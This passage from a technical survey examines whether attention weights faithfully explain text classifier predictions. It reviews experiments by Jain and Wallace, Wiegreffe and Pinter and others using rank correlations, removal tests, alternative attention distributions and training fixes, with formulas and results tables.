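$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $C$ is the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

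Suppose attention ranks four words in the order "She", "R.N.", "Ohio", "in", while leave-one-out ranks them "R.N.", "She", "in", "Ohio". The two methods agree on the order of four of the six word pairs, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Disagreeing on "Ohio" and "in" lowers tau as much as disagreeing on "She" and "R.N.", even if neither "Ohio" nor "in" has any real effect on the prediction.

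For leave-one-out, they also needed a measure of how far the output moves when a word is gone. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the label probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \left| \hat{y}_k - \hat{y}'_k \right|$$

If removing "She" lowers the probability of nurse from 0.92 to 0.80 and raises the probability of dentist from 0.08 to 0.20, the distance between the two predictions is 0.12. It would also be 0.12 if the probabilities moved by the same amounts in the other direction.

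The gradient score is the absolute value of the rate at which the output changes as a word's embedding grows or shrinks. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed it, so the score omits any effect a word has by drawing attention to another word. Leave-one-out includes that effect because the classifier recomputes all the weights after the word is removed.

They trained a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with attention on seven two-label tasks, and trained the "average" encoder, which doesn't mix words, for comparison. They then computed tau for every test text. The table gives the averages, with a range where the averages for the two labels differ.

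| Task | Average words | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, no mixing | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (sentiment of whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ADR Tweets (whether a tweet reports a drug's side effect) | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
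| AG News (business or world news) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute, discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

A tau of 0.40 means the two methods agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. A tau of 0.69 corresponds to about 85%, and the 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups to about 55%. The BiLSTM was good at telling hockey from baseball, with an F1 score of 0.94, but its attention weights gave almost no indication of which words it used. The same task gave a tau of about 0.65 without mixing, so the texts don't explain the low agreement.

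On the longer texts, nearly every correlation was statistically significant, including on IMDB, where the average correlation was only 0.37. A long text has thousands of word pairs, enough to detect even a weak relationship, so significance doesn't show that a heat map is accurate.

### Why mixing weakens the agreement

Jain and Wallace attribute the weak agreement to contextual mixing in the BiLSTM. A short calculation shows what difference it makes. Without mixing, removing word $t$ only rescales the other words' weights, so the pooled vector $c$ moves by

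$$c_{-t} - c = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(c - h_t)$$

where $c_{-t}$ is the vector after the removal. The attention weight directly multiplies the effect. With the weights from the earlier example, the factor is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 for "She" and 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for "R.N.". Removing "She" then has the larger effect unless the vector of "R.N." is more than 2.2 times as far from $c$ in the direction that separates nurses from dentists.

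That second factor, the distance between $h_t$ and $c$, is one reason the agreement isn't perfect even without mixing. A heavily weighted word whose vector is close to the average adds little that the other words don't already supply.

In a BiLSTM, removing "She" also changes the states at other positions, which reach the output through their own attention weights, so the total effect can be large even when the weight on "She" is small. A word's gradient can also be large when its attention weight is small. If the encoder doesn't mix information between words, a word affects the output only through its own state, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. In a BiLSTM, the word can affect the output through the state at every position, and each state has its own weight.

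This also means that some of the agreement at 0.69 comes from how the comparison is set up. The agreement is still informative because it holds in the case where the weight has a clear interpretation.

The main objection to the experiment is that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is ground truth. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a word, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of words that duplicate each other. If a biography contains both "nurse" and "R.N.", removing either may change nothing, even though the classifier depends on having at least one of them. Jain and Wallace accept that these measures are imperfect and that nobody has established how high the correlation should be.

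They also considered whether irrelevant words were lowering tau, as "Ohio" and "in" do in the example above. Such noise should also lower tau between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention, by 0.2 or more on average. The agreement between attention and leave-one-out was also about 0.375 higher without mixing than with the BiLSTM. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low numbers. Tau over all the words can't rule out that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words.

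### Removing attention until the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a less demanding test. They left the words in the text, set some attention weights to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This measures the importance of the states that enter the attention layer, regardless of what the encoder has mixed into them. If attention weights fail this test, they don't reliably show the importance of even the layer's own inputs.

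They used four datasets with five or ten labels each: Yahoo Answers questions sorted by topic, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted by rating. Some of their classifiers followed the hierarchical design by Yang and colleagues, with attention over words and then over sentences, and others had a single layer of attention over all the words. They built three versions of each design, one with a bidirectional GRU encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby positions, and one with no encoder.

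"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first compared removing the most attended sentence with removing another sentence at random, using hierarchical classifiers with GRUs. In about 8% to 12% of texts, only removing the most attended sentence changed the label. It was much rarer for only the random removal to change it, so attention did carry some information about which sentences mattered. But in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the label, even though most of the texts had ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them can be enough for the classifier to choose the same label.

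They then removed items in order of attention, starting with the largest weight, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this with three other orders:

- random order
- the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each weight, largest first
- the weight multiplied by that gradient, largest first

Removing items in order of attention usually changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but often much later than in gradient order. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order was faster outnumbered those where the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. These results show that attention often misses a much smaller set of items whose removal would change the label,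 even though the gradient order isn't the best possible one. Finding the best order would require trying every set of items.

Changing a label also took surprisingly many removals. Under at least one of the rankings, half the texts in several classifiers kept their label until all or nearly all of the attention weights were gone. A heat map typically draws the eye to a few strongly coloured words, but in these cases the classifier could assign the same label without those words' attention weights.

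The encoder made a large difference here too. In the classifiers with a single attention layer, labels changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the GRU, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a GRU spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many positions, which makes the classifier insensitive to losing any one of them.

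Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion about states. They collected the most attended state from every test text and estimated its mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then repeated this for the second most attended state, the third, and so on. With a BiLSTM and additive attention (the type with a $\tanh$ in its score), states with more attention consistently tended to carry more information about the output, though the order was unreliable when the weights were close.

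The mutual information result is compatible with the results by Serrano and Smith. Mutual information is measured over a whole test set, so the most attended states can be the most informative on average even when the ranking for a particular text is wrong. A state can also carry a lot of information about the output without being necessary for it, if other states carry the same information. Both results concern encoder states rather than words, so neither justifies a heat map over words when the encoder mixes information from several words into each state.

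### Evidence for and against a label

The gradient order also starts with the items that raise the probability of the winning label, an advantage separate from measuring importance more precisely. Attention weights are never negative, so ranking by attention can start with an item that lowers that probability, and removing the item then raises it.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier predicts a negative rating, which "horrible" supports and "good" counts against. Raw attention gives positive scores to both phrases, so a reader could take either as a reason for the negative rating.

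Their test takes the word $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes or masks it, and measures the change in the probability of the predicted label:

$$\Delta C = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus x^*)$$

A word with a positive score should have a positive $\Delta C$, meaning that confidence in the prediction drops when the word is removed. If the signs differ, the word counts as a violation. Results are averaged over three ways of removing the word: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

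The table gives the share of violations, averaged over datasets. The first column covers models with attention pooling. The second covers two transformers that answer questions about images, so it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | Attention pooling | Vision-and-language transformers |
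|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores. Multiplying it by the gradient helped in both columns. In some text classifiers this nearly eliminated the violations, which fell from 31% to 2% on Yelp and from 28% to 3% on AG News.

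Some of the improvement comes from the gradient's size rather than its sign. When Liu and colleagues multiplied attention by only the gradient's sign, violations on AG News fell from 28% to 18%. When they used only the gradient's size, which leaves no negative scores, violations fell to 7%. A word with a large attention weight and a tiny gradient has almost no effect, so removing it may slightly raise or lower the probability. Many violations probably involve words like this rather than words that strongly oppose the label.

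Kendall's tau, as Jain and Wallace used it, can't detect the sign problem, because both of their importance measures ignore whether a word raises or lowers the probability of the predicted label. A heat map could have a high tau and still highlight words that made the predicted label less likely. Suppose a classifier labels a woman's biography "dentist" and puts its largest weight on "she". Removing "she" may make "dentist" more likely, because "she" was evidence for "nurse". An auditor who read the heat map as a list of reasons for the label would conclude that the classifier associates women with dentistry, when "she" actually counted as evidence against that label.

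### Tests on transformers in 2025 and 2026

Most of the classifiers in these early experiments used LSTMs, GRUs or convolutions, which transformers have largely replaced. In August 2025, Eggen and colleagues compared attention with other methods on BERT, using SST-2, IMDb and a version of AG News with more than two topics. They measured two properties of each ranking:

- Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted label's probability after masking the highest-ranked words, in amounts up to half the text. A higher number is better, because masking important words should hurt the prediction.
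- Sufficiency is the average drop when only the highest-ranked words remain. A lower number is better, because the important words should be nearly enough by themselves.

The strongest method overall was SHAP, which masks many combinations of words to estimate each word's Shapley value for the prediction. Eggen and colleagues also computed several kinds of Shapley value from attention weights. For the best of these, they multiplied the classification token's attention weights by their positive gradients and averaged the results over all layers and heads. In this version, a word adds the same amount to any group of words it joins, so its Shapley value is proportional to its gradient-weighted attention.

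| Method | SST-2 compr. | SST-2 suff. | IMDb compr. | IMDb suff. | AG News compr. | AG News suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

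On SST-2, attention alone scored a little less than halfway from random to SHAP on both measures. Adding gradients closed nearly all of the remaining gap. On IMDb, gradient-weighted attention was better than SHAP on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so neither is clearly better for long reviews. Attention between all pairs of words was less useful than attention from the classification token. Its comprehensiveness was only 0.098 on SST-2 and 0.051 on AG News.

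The comparison somewhat favours SHAP, because SHAP computes its scores by masking words and the tests also mask words. Gradient-weighted attention doesn't have this advantage but still did far better than attention alone. It also needs much less compute than SHAP, because it takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, while SHAP takes many forward passes for each text.

Eggen and colleagues point out that these tests measure only effects on the output, while attention weights may describe how the model relates words to each other. That is a fair defence of using attention to study language models. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether "she" changed a prediction, because that is an effect on the output.

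Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested versions of Llama with about 8 billion parameters and Mistral with about 7 billion. Their attention baseline was the raw attention in the last layer. They used a "soft" form of the two tests, in which a word's score sets the probability of keeping its embedding rather than replacing it with zeros. This is meant to avoid the unnatural texts that result from deleting a fixed list of words.

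Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in earlier versions of this test. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, so it can do better on the test without ranking the words any better. With Llama on IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. Random scores also did much better on the old sufficiency measure, with 0.132 against 0.052 for attention (higher is better). Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of words. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results into a single number, with higher values better on both measures. After this correction, attention beat random scores for sufficiency on IMDb in both models.

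| Average over five datasets | Random | Raw attention | Four gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, one model | 0.427 | 0.493 | 0.500–0.505 |
| Sufficiency, the other model | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.458–0.467 |
| Comprehensiveness, one model | 0.779 | 0.768 | 0.864–0.887 |
| Comprehensiveness, the other model | 0.499 | 0.507 | 0.490–0.517 |

On average, raw attention was about as good as the gradient-based methods at finding words that preserve the model's answer (sufficiency), but no better than random scores at finding words whose removal disrupts it (comprehensiveness). These averages include two text generation tasks, but the results for the three classification tasks are similar. Attention beat random scores on sufficiency in all six combinations of task and model, and on comprehensiveness in three of the six.

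Redundancy may again explain the low comprehensiveness. The words with the most attention and the rest of the text can each contain enough evidence to support an answer. In that case, a low weight on "she" doesn't show that the model ignores "she". But these results also depend on a test that doesn't always separate good methods from bad ones. On SST-2, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods in one of the models. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text.

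Together with the BERT results, this suggests that attention alone is still a weak measure of influence in transformers, and that gradients usually improve it. The size of the improvement depends on the model and the test.

### Training attention to follow importance

The tests above examine the classifier as it is. Several researchers have instead changed how a classifier is trained so that its attention weights correspond more closely to the words it uses.

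The most direct approach is to show the classifier which words should get the weight. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to identify one party's sentiment towards another. Annotators had marked the words that express the sentiment, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". During training, an additional penalty pushed the attention weights towards the marked words. This improved performance by four to eight points, and readers going through the words in order of attention could find the most influential one sooner.

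Mihaila's ExpNet also learned from marked words, but it left the classifier unchanged, so it could only produce a different description of it. Zhong and colleagues changed the classifier, which can make the marked words more important to its predictions. However, moving attention weight from "She" to "R.N." wouldn't guarantee that the classifier had stopped using "She", because an LSTM mixes information from different words.

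Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to fix the states themselves. They argue that training an LSTM only to predict labels gives it no reason to preserve each word's identity, so the state at a position can lose its connection to the word there. They added a word-level objective to the training. Their simplest version, called tying, penalises the distance between each state and its word's embedding:

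$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the LSTM also learns to fill in masked words, which requires it to retain more information about the words themselves.

To see why this should matter, it helps to apply the final layer to each state separately. Because that layer is linear until the last step, and the weights sum to one,

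$$W_o c + b_o = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \,(W_o h_t + b_o)$$

The prediction is therefore a weighted average of what each position would predict by itself. If every position would predict nearly the same thing, the attention weights make almost no difference. Tutek and Šnajder found this pattern in ordinary BiLSTMs. On AG News, single positions gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89, although most words in a news story are weak evidence of its topic. Tying lowered this average to 0.62 on AG News and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST. It also brought neutral words much closer to an even split between the two labels, as expected if their states described the words themselves.

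Tying also made the predictions more dependent on the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights on IMDB lowered the F1 score of an ordinary BiLSTM by 13.4 points and that of the tied version by 43.3 points. On SST, the drops were 5.0 and 18.0 points. With normal weights, tying lowered F1 by only about one point on both tasks.

When a classifier depends more on its attention weights, they are a better candidate for explaining its predictions, but showing that dependence doesn't directly test faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder didn't remove the most attended words to see whether those words had the most influence. They define a faithful weight partly by whether people would find the word relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

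The effect was also often weaker in deeper networks. With three LSTM layers instead of one, the tied version lost 21.3 points on IMDB when its attention weights were shuffled. The ordinary version lost just 1.4, so its attention weights had almost no effect on its predictions. Tutek and Šnajder describe their method as "by no means foolproof".

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the states alone and added a second number for each word. The pooled vector becomes

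$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, s_{x_t} h_t$$

where $s_{x_t}$ is a learned score that depends only on which word stands at position $t$. "She" has the same score in every text, whatever surrounds it. In the simplest version, the classifier learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries of the result. The idea is to give the classifier a source of information about individual words that the encoder hasn't mixed.

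They tested this with five encoders and five datasets, removing words from the input in order of importance until the label changed. The table shows the average share of words they had to remove, with and without the simplest version of the scaling. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each word separately, the convolutional network (CNN) combines information from nearby words, and the other three can combine information from across the whole text.

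| Encoder | Attention weight, unscaled | Attention weight, scaled | Weight × gradient, unscaled | Weight × gradient, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 41% | 43% | 17% | 15% |
| CNN | 45% | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| LSTM | 56% | 48% | 44% | 20% |
| GRU | 57% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| BERT | 59% | 46% | 52% | 29% |

The unscaled columns again show the effect of mixing. BERT needed the most removals and the MLP the fewest. Scaling reduced the difference between encoders, with the largest gains for those that mix the most. On long hospital records, the best ranking needed an average of 44 removals with scaling and 220 without it. Classification performance stayed about the same.

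Most of the gain, however, requires the gradient. When words were ranked by attention weight alone, the scaled classifiers still needed 43% to 48% of them removed before the label changed. With additive attention, removing only the top word by attention weight changed the label in 7.3% of texts after scaling, compared with 8.4% before. When Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied the weight by its gradient, scaling raised the figure from 11.7% to 14.0%. The formula suggests that this is because a word's share in the sum is now $\alpha_t s_{x_t}$, and the attention weight is only part of it. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ contains $s_{x_t}$ as a factor, so it recovers the part that a heat map of the attention weights alone would leave out.

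It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better explanations. Scaling usually reduced the number of removals for leave-one-out and for gradient-based rankings that don't use attention. The scaled classifiers may depend on fewer words, which would make their labels easier to change under any reasonable ranking. That could be useful, because a shorter explanation is easier to check. BERT remained the hardest case. Even with scaling and gradients, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to remove 31% of the words in the tweets about drug side effects with one type of attention and 50% with the other.

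## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace had a second argument against using attention weights as explanations. If a classifier gives the same output with very different weights, they argued, the learned weights can't be the reason for that output. Their example is a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. Jain and Wallace then found a second set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Heat maps of the two sets of weights would therefore suggest different reasons for the same score.

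The second set of weights is an alternative attention distribution, meaning one that is unlike the learned weights but leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.

### Why many weightings fit one output

With attention pooling, the output before the final softmax is a weighted average of what each position would predict by itself. Suppose a classifier chooses between nurse and dentist, and we express its output as log-odds, where 0 means that the two labels are equally likely and positive numbers favour nurse. By themselves, the positions of "She", "R.N." and "Ohio" would give log-odds of 2, 4 and 0. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produce

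$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.0$$

and weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 produce

$$0 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.0$$

Both sets of attention weights give "nurse" a probability of 0.88. The first heat map would have most of its colour on "She", and the second would have none there.

The three weights only have to sum to one and produce log-odds of 2.0, so one of them is free to vary. In a text of 179 words, the average length in the IMDB dataset, 177 are free. But weights can't be negative, so fewer sets of weights can produce an extreme output. In this example, log-odds of 4 are possible only if "R.N." has all the weight. So we should expect alternative distributions to be hard to find when a prediction depends on a few decisive words.

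### Shuffled and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights. For each test text, they kept the encoder's states, randomly reassigned the learned weights to different positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In the film review, the median change was 0.006. The output also changed little for many texts in their other datasets, including texts where a single word had a very large weight. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that single positions in an ordinary BiLSTM often favour the same label.

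Next they searched for the most different weights that would still give nearly the same output. To measure how much two sets of weights differ, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \alpha'_t}{2}$$

A term with a weight of zero counts as zero. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both sets. For the two weightings of "She", "R.N." and "Ohio" above, the divergence is 0.42.

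For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search for weights that diverged as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the output by at most 0.01. The divergence was often close to 0.69. Their appendix gives one example from each of several tasks, in which the output changed by 0.001 for hockey or baseball, 0.002 for drug side effects, 0.004 for IMDB, 0.005 for SST and 0.006 for AG News. Very different alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the largest learned weight was high.

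The main exception was the diabetes task. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these hospital records are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction fails without enough weight on them. When the classifier predicted no diabetes, very different weights could give the same prediction. A heat map may therefore be more informative for one label than for the other.

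### Two objections from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other importance measures, but objected to this second argument. Their first objection was that the classifier computes attention weights from the encoder's states, using a component trained with the rest of the model, so the weights aren't free parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

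In the nurse example, suppose "He" would give log-odds of −2 by itself, the encoder doesn't mix words, and "He" gets the same attention weight as "She". With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, replacing "She" with "He" lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to −1.2, and the label changes to dentist. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the log-odds stay at 2.0. Both weightings give the same prediction for the woman's biography, but only the first describes a classifier that is biased against male nurses. An auditor can't tell from an alternative distribution for a single text which of these classifiers is the real one.

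The second objection was that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another one doesn't make the first false. For example, a review may contain three complaints, each enough for a negative label. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and replied that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The objection also doesn't fit Jain and Wallace's example very well, since "was" isn't a second complaint. If attending to "was" gives the same prediction, that is probably because the encoder has already mixed information from "waste" and other words into that position.

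### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTMs and six of the same datasets. In the first, they checked whether a task needs attention at all by retraining each classifier with equal weights on all words and comparing F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
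| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention weights made little difference on SST and the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

Training a classifier with uniform attention weights is a sensible way to check whether the task requires learned attention, but a classifier that learns with attention can come to depend on it even when the task doesn't require it. On IMDB, a classifier trained with uniform weights lost only 2.3 points, but an ordinary BiLSTM lost 13.4 points when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled its attention weights after training.

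In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much the weights vary between training runs. They trained eight more classifiers per dataset, changing only the random seed, and compared the new weights with the original ones. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for this group are less remarkable. A heat map of the weights may be faithful to its own classifier, but a pattern that changes with the random seed is weak evidence of which words matter for the task.

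### Learned weights as guides

The third test measures whether the learned weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately, and trained it with a fixed set of weights for each text. They compared uniform weights, weights the MLP learned itself, weights copied from the BiLSTM, and weights from a rival model, the subject of their fourth test. The table gives F1 scores.

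| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights on every dataset, and slightly better than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. Since the MLP processes each word without its neighbours, Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights contain some information about how important individual words are.

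That information is about which words help predict the label, though, and the BiLSTM may have used other words. The BiLSTM also reads the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights may carry information about context that the MLP couldn't get from single words. The result makes it harder to dismiss the weights as meaningless, but it doesn't directly test their faithfulness.

### A rival model with different weights

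The fourth test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own first objection. They trained a complete second classifier to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original classifier and $a$ is the rival. TVD is the total variation distance between their predictions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln(\alpha_{a,t}/\alpha_{b,t})$, which grows as the weights move apart. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more different weights at the expense of matching predictions. The rival has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't choose them separately for each review.

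These are the most accurate rivals whose weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4:

| Dataset | Original F1 | Rival F1 | Average change in prediction | Average divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Coherent models with quite different attention weights exist, and they classify about as well as the originals. Forcing the weights apart accounts for only part of the change in predictions, because a model trained only to match the original's predictions ($\lambda = 0$) still differed from them by 0.008 to 0.032. On SST, the weights could change almost as much as the measure allows without meaningfully changing the predictions.

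The rival models' weights were still more constrained than those Jain and Wallace found with separate searches. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the rival model still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Pushing the weights further apart also reduced performance on some tasks. For diabetes, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are considerably harder to manipulate than the earlier experiment suggested.

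They also point out that the MLP scored lower with the rivals' weights than with the original weights on three of the four datasets, and lower even than with uniform weights on SST and IMDB. The exception was anemia, where the rival's weights had stayed closer to the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training that a rival can't easily replace.

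The same numbers also support Jain and Wallace. The IMDB rival had an F1 score of 0.905 with its own LSTM, but an MLP using its weights scored only 0.700. The rival was therefore accurate even though its heat maps highlighted unhelpful words. Presumably its LSTM carried the useful information to the positions it attended to. Wen and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained similar rivals and measured the information in the states. States that received more attention still tended to carry more information about the output.

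### What survives of each argument

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative distributions exist for LSTMs on some tasks, and they say this should worry anyone looking for one true, faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights might be very unlikely under a classifier's own attention component. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) say that such alternatives are less common than others had claimed, and that the value of attention depends on the task and dataset.

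Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, as some of the work that Wiegreffe and Pinter cite allows, then a second plausible explanation doesn't undermine the first. People would have to judge whether each one is convincing, and Jain and Wallace didn't ask anyone to do this. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem if an explanation has to be faithful. An auditor looking for bias needs a faithful explanation, so the looser definition doesn't help.

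The learned weights are the ones the classifier used in its calculation, even if other weights would have produced the same output. The existence of those other weights therefore doesn't support Jain and Wallace's stronger claim, that the learned weights can't be the reason for the output. A shop's sales records aren't wrong just because other combinations of sales would have given the same daily takings. Their narrower claim still holds, since a large weight on "waste" doesn't show that the prediction needed that weight. The rival models also show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee an informative heat map when the encoder mixes information across words.

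Recent papers still cite the argument in both forms. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that non-uniqueness fundamentally undermines visualizations of raw attention as causal explanations, while noting that they are still widely used for debugging. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes only that researchers can't tell which patterns matter by looking at the weights, and should change the heads and observe the effect. The second conclusion is closer to what the experiments support.

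### When self-attention weights are not unique

Jain and Wallace asked whether different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues asked a stricter question about transformers, which was whether different weights could give exactly the same output vector from an attention head. If they can, replacing one set of weights with the other changes nothing later in the network.

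At each position, a head's output is the sum of the tokens' transformed value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In BERT, these vectors have only 64 independent dimensions per head, so keeping the output the same imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights. The requirement that the weights sum to one adds another. A text with more than 65 tokens has more weights than conditions, so the weights can change without changing the output. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output.

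The median biography in Bias in Bios has 72 tokens, or 74 with the two that BERT adds. Since a head's output has only 64 dimensions, each row of weights can change in at least 9 independent ways without changing that output. "She is an R.N. in Ohio" has far fewer than 64 tokens, so a head's output will usually determine its weights uniquely. But different weights could still lead to the same probability of nurse, because the final prediction has far fewer dimensions than the head's output.

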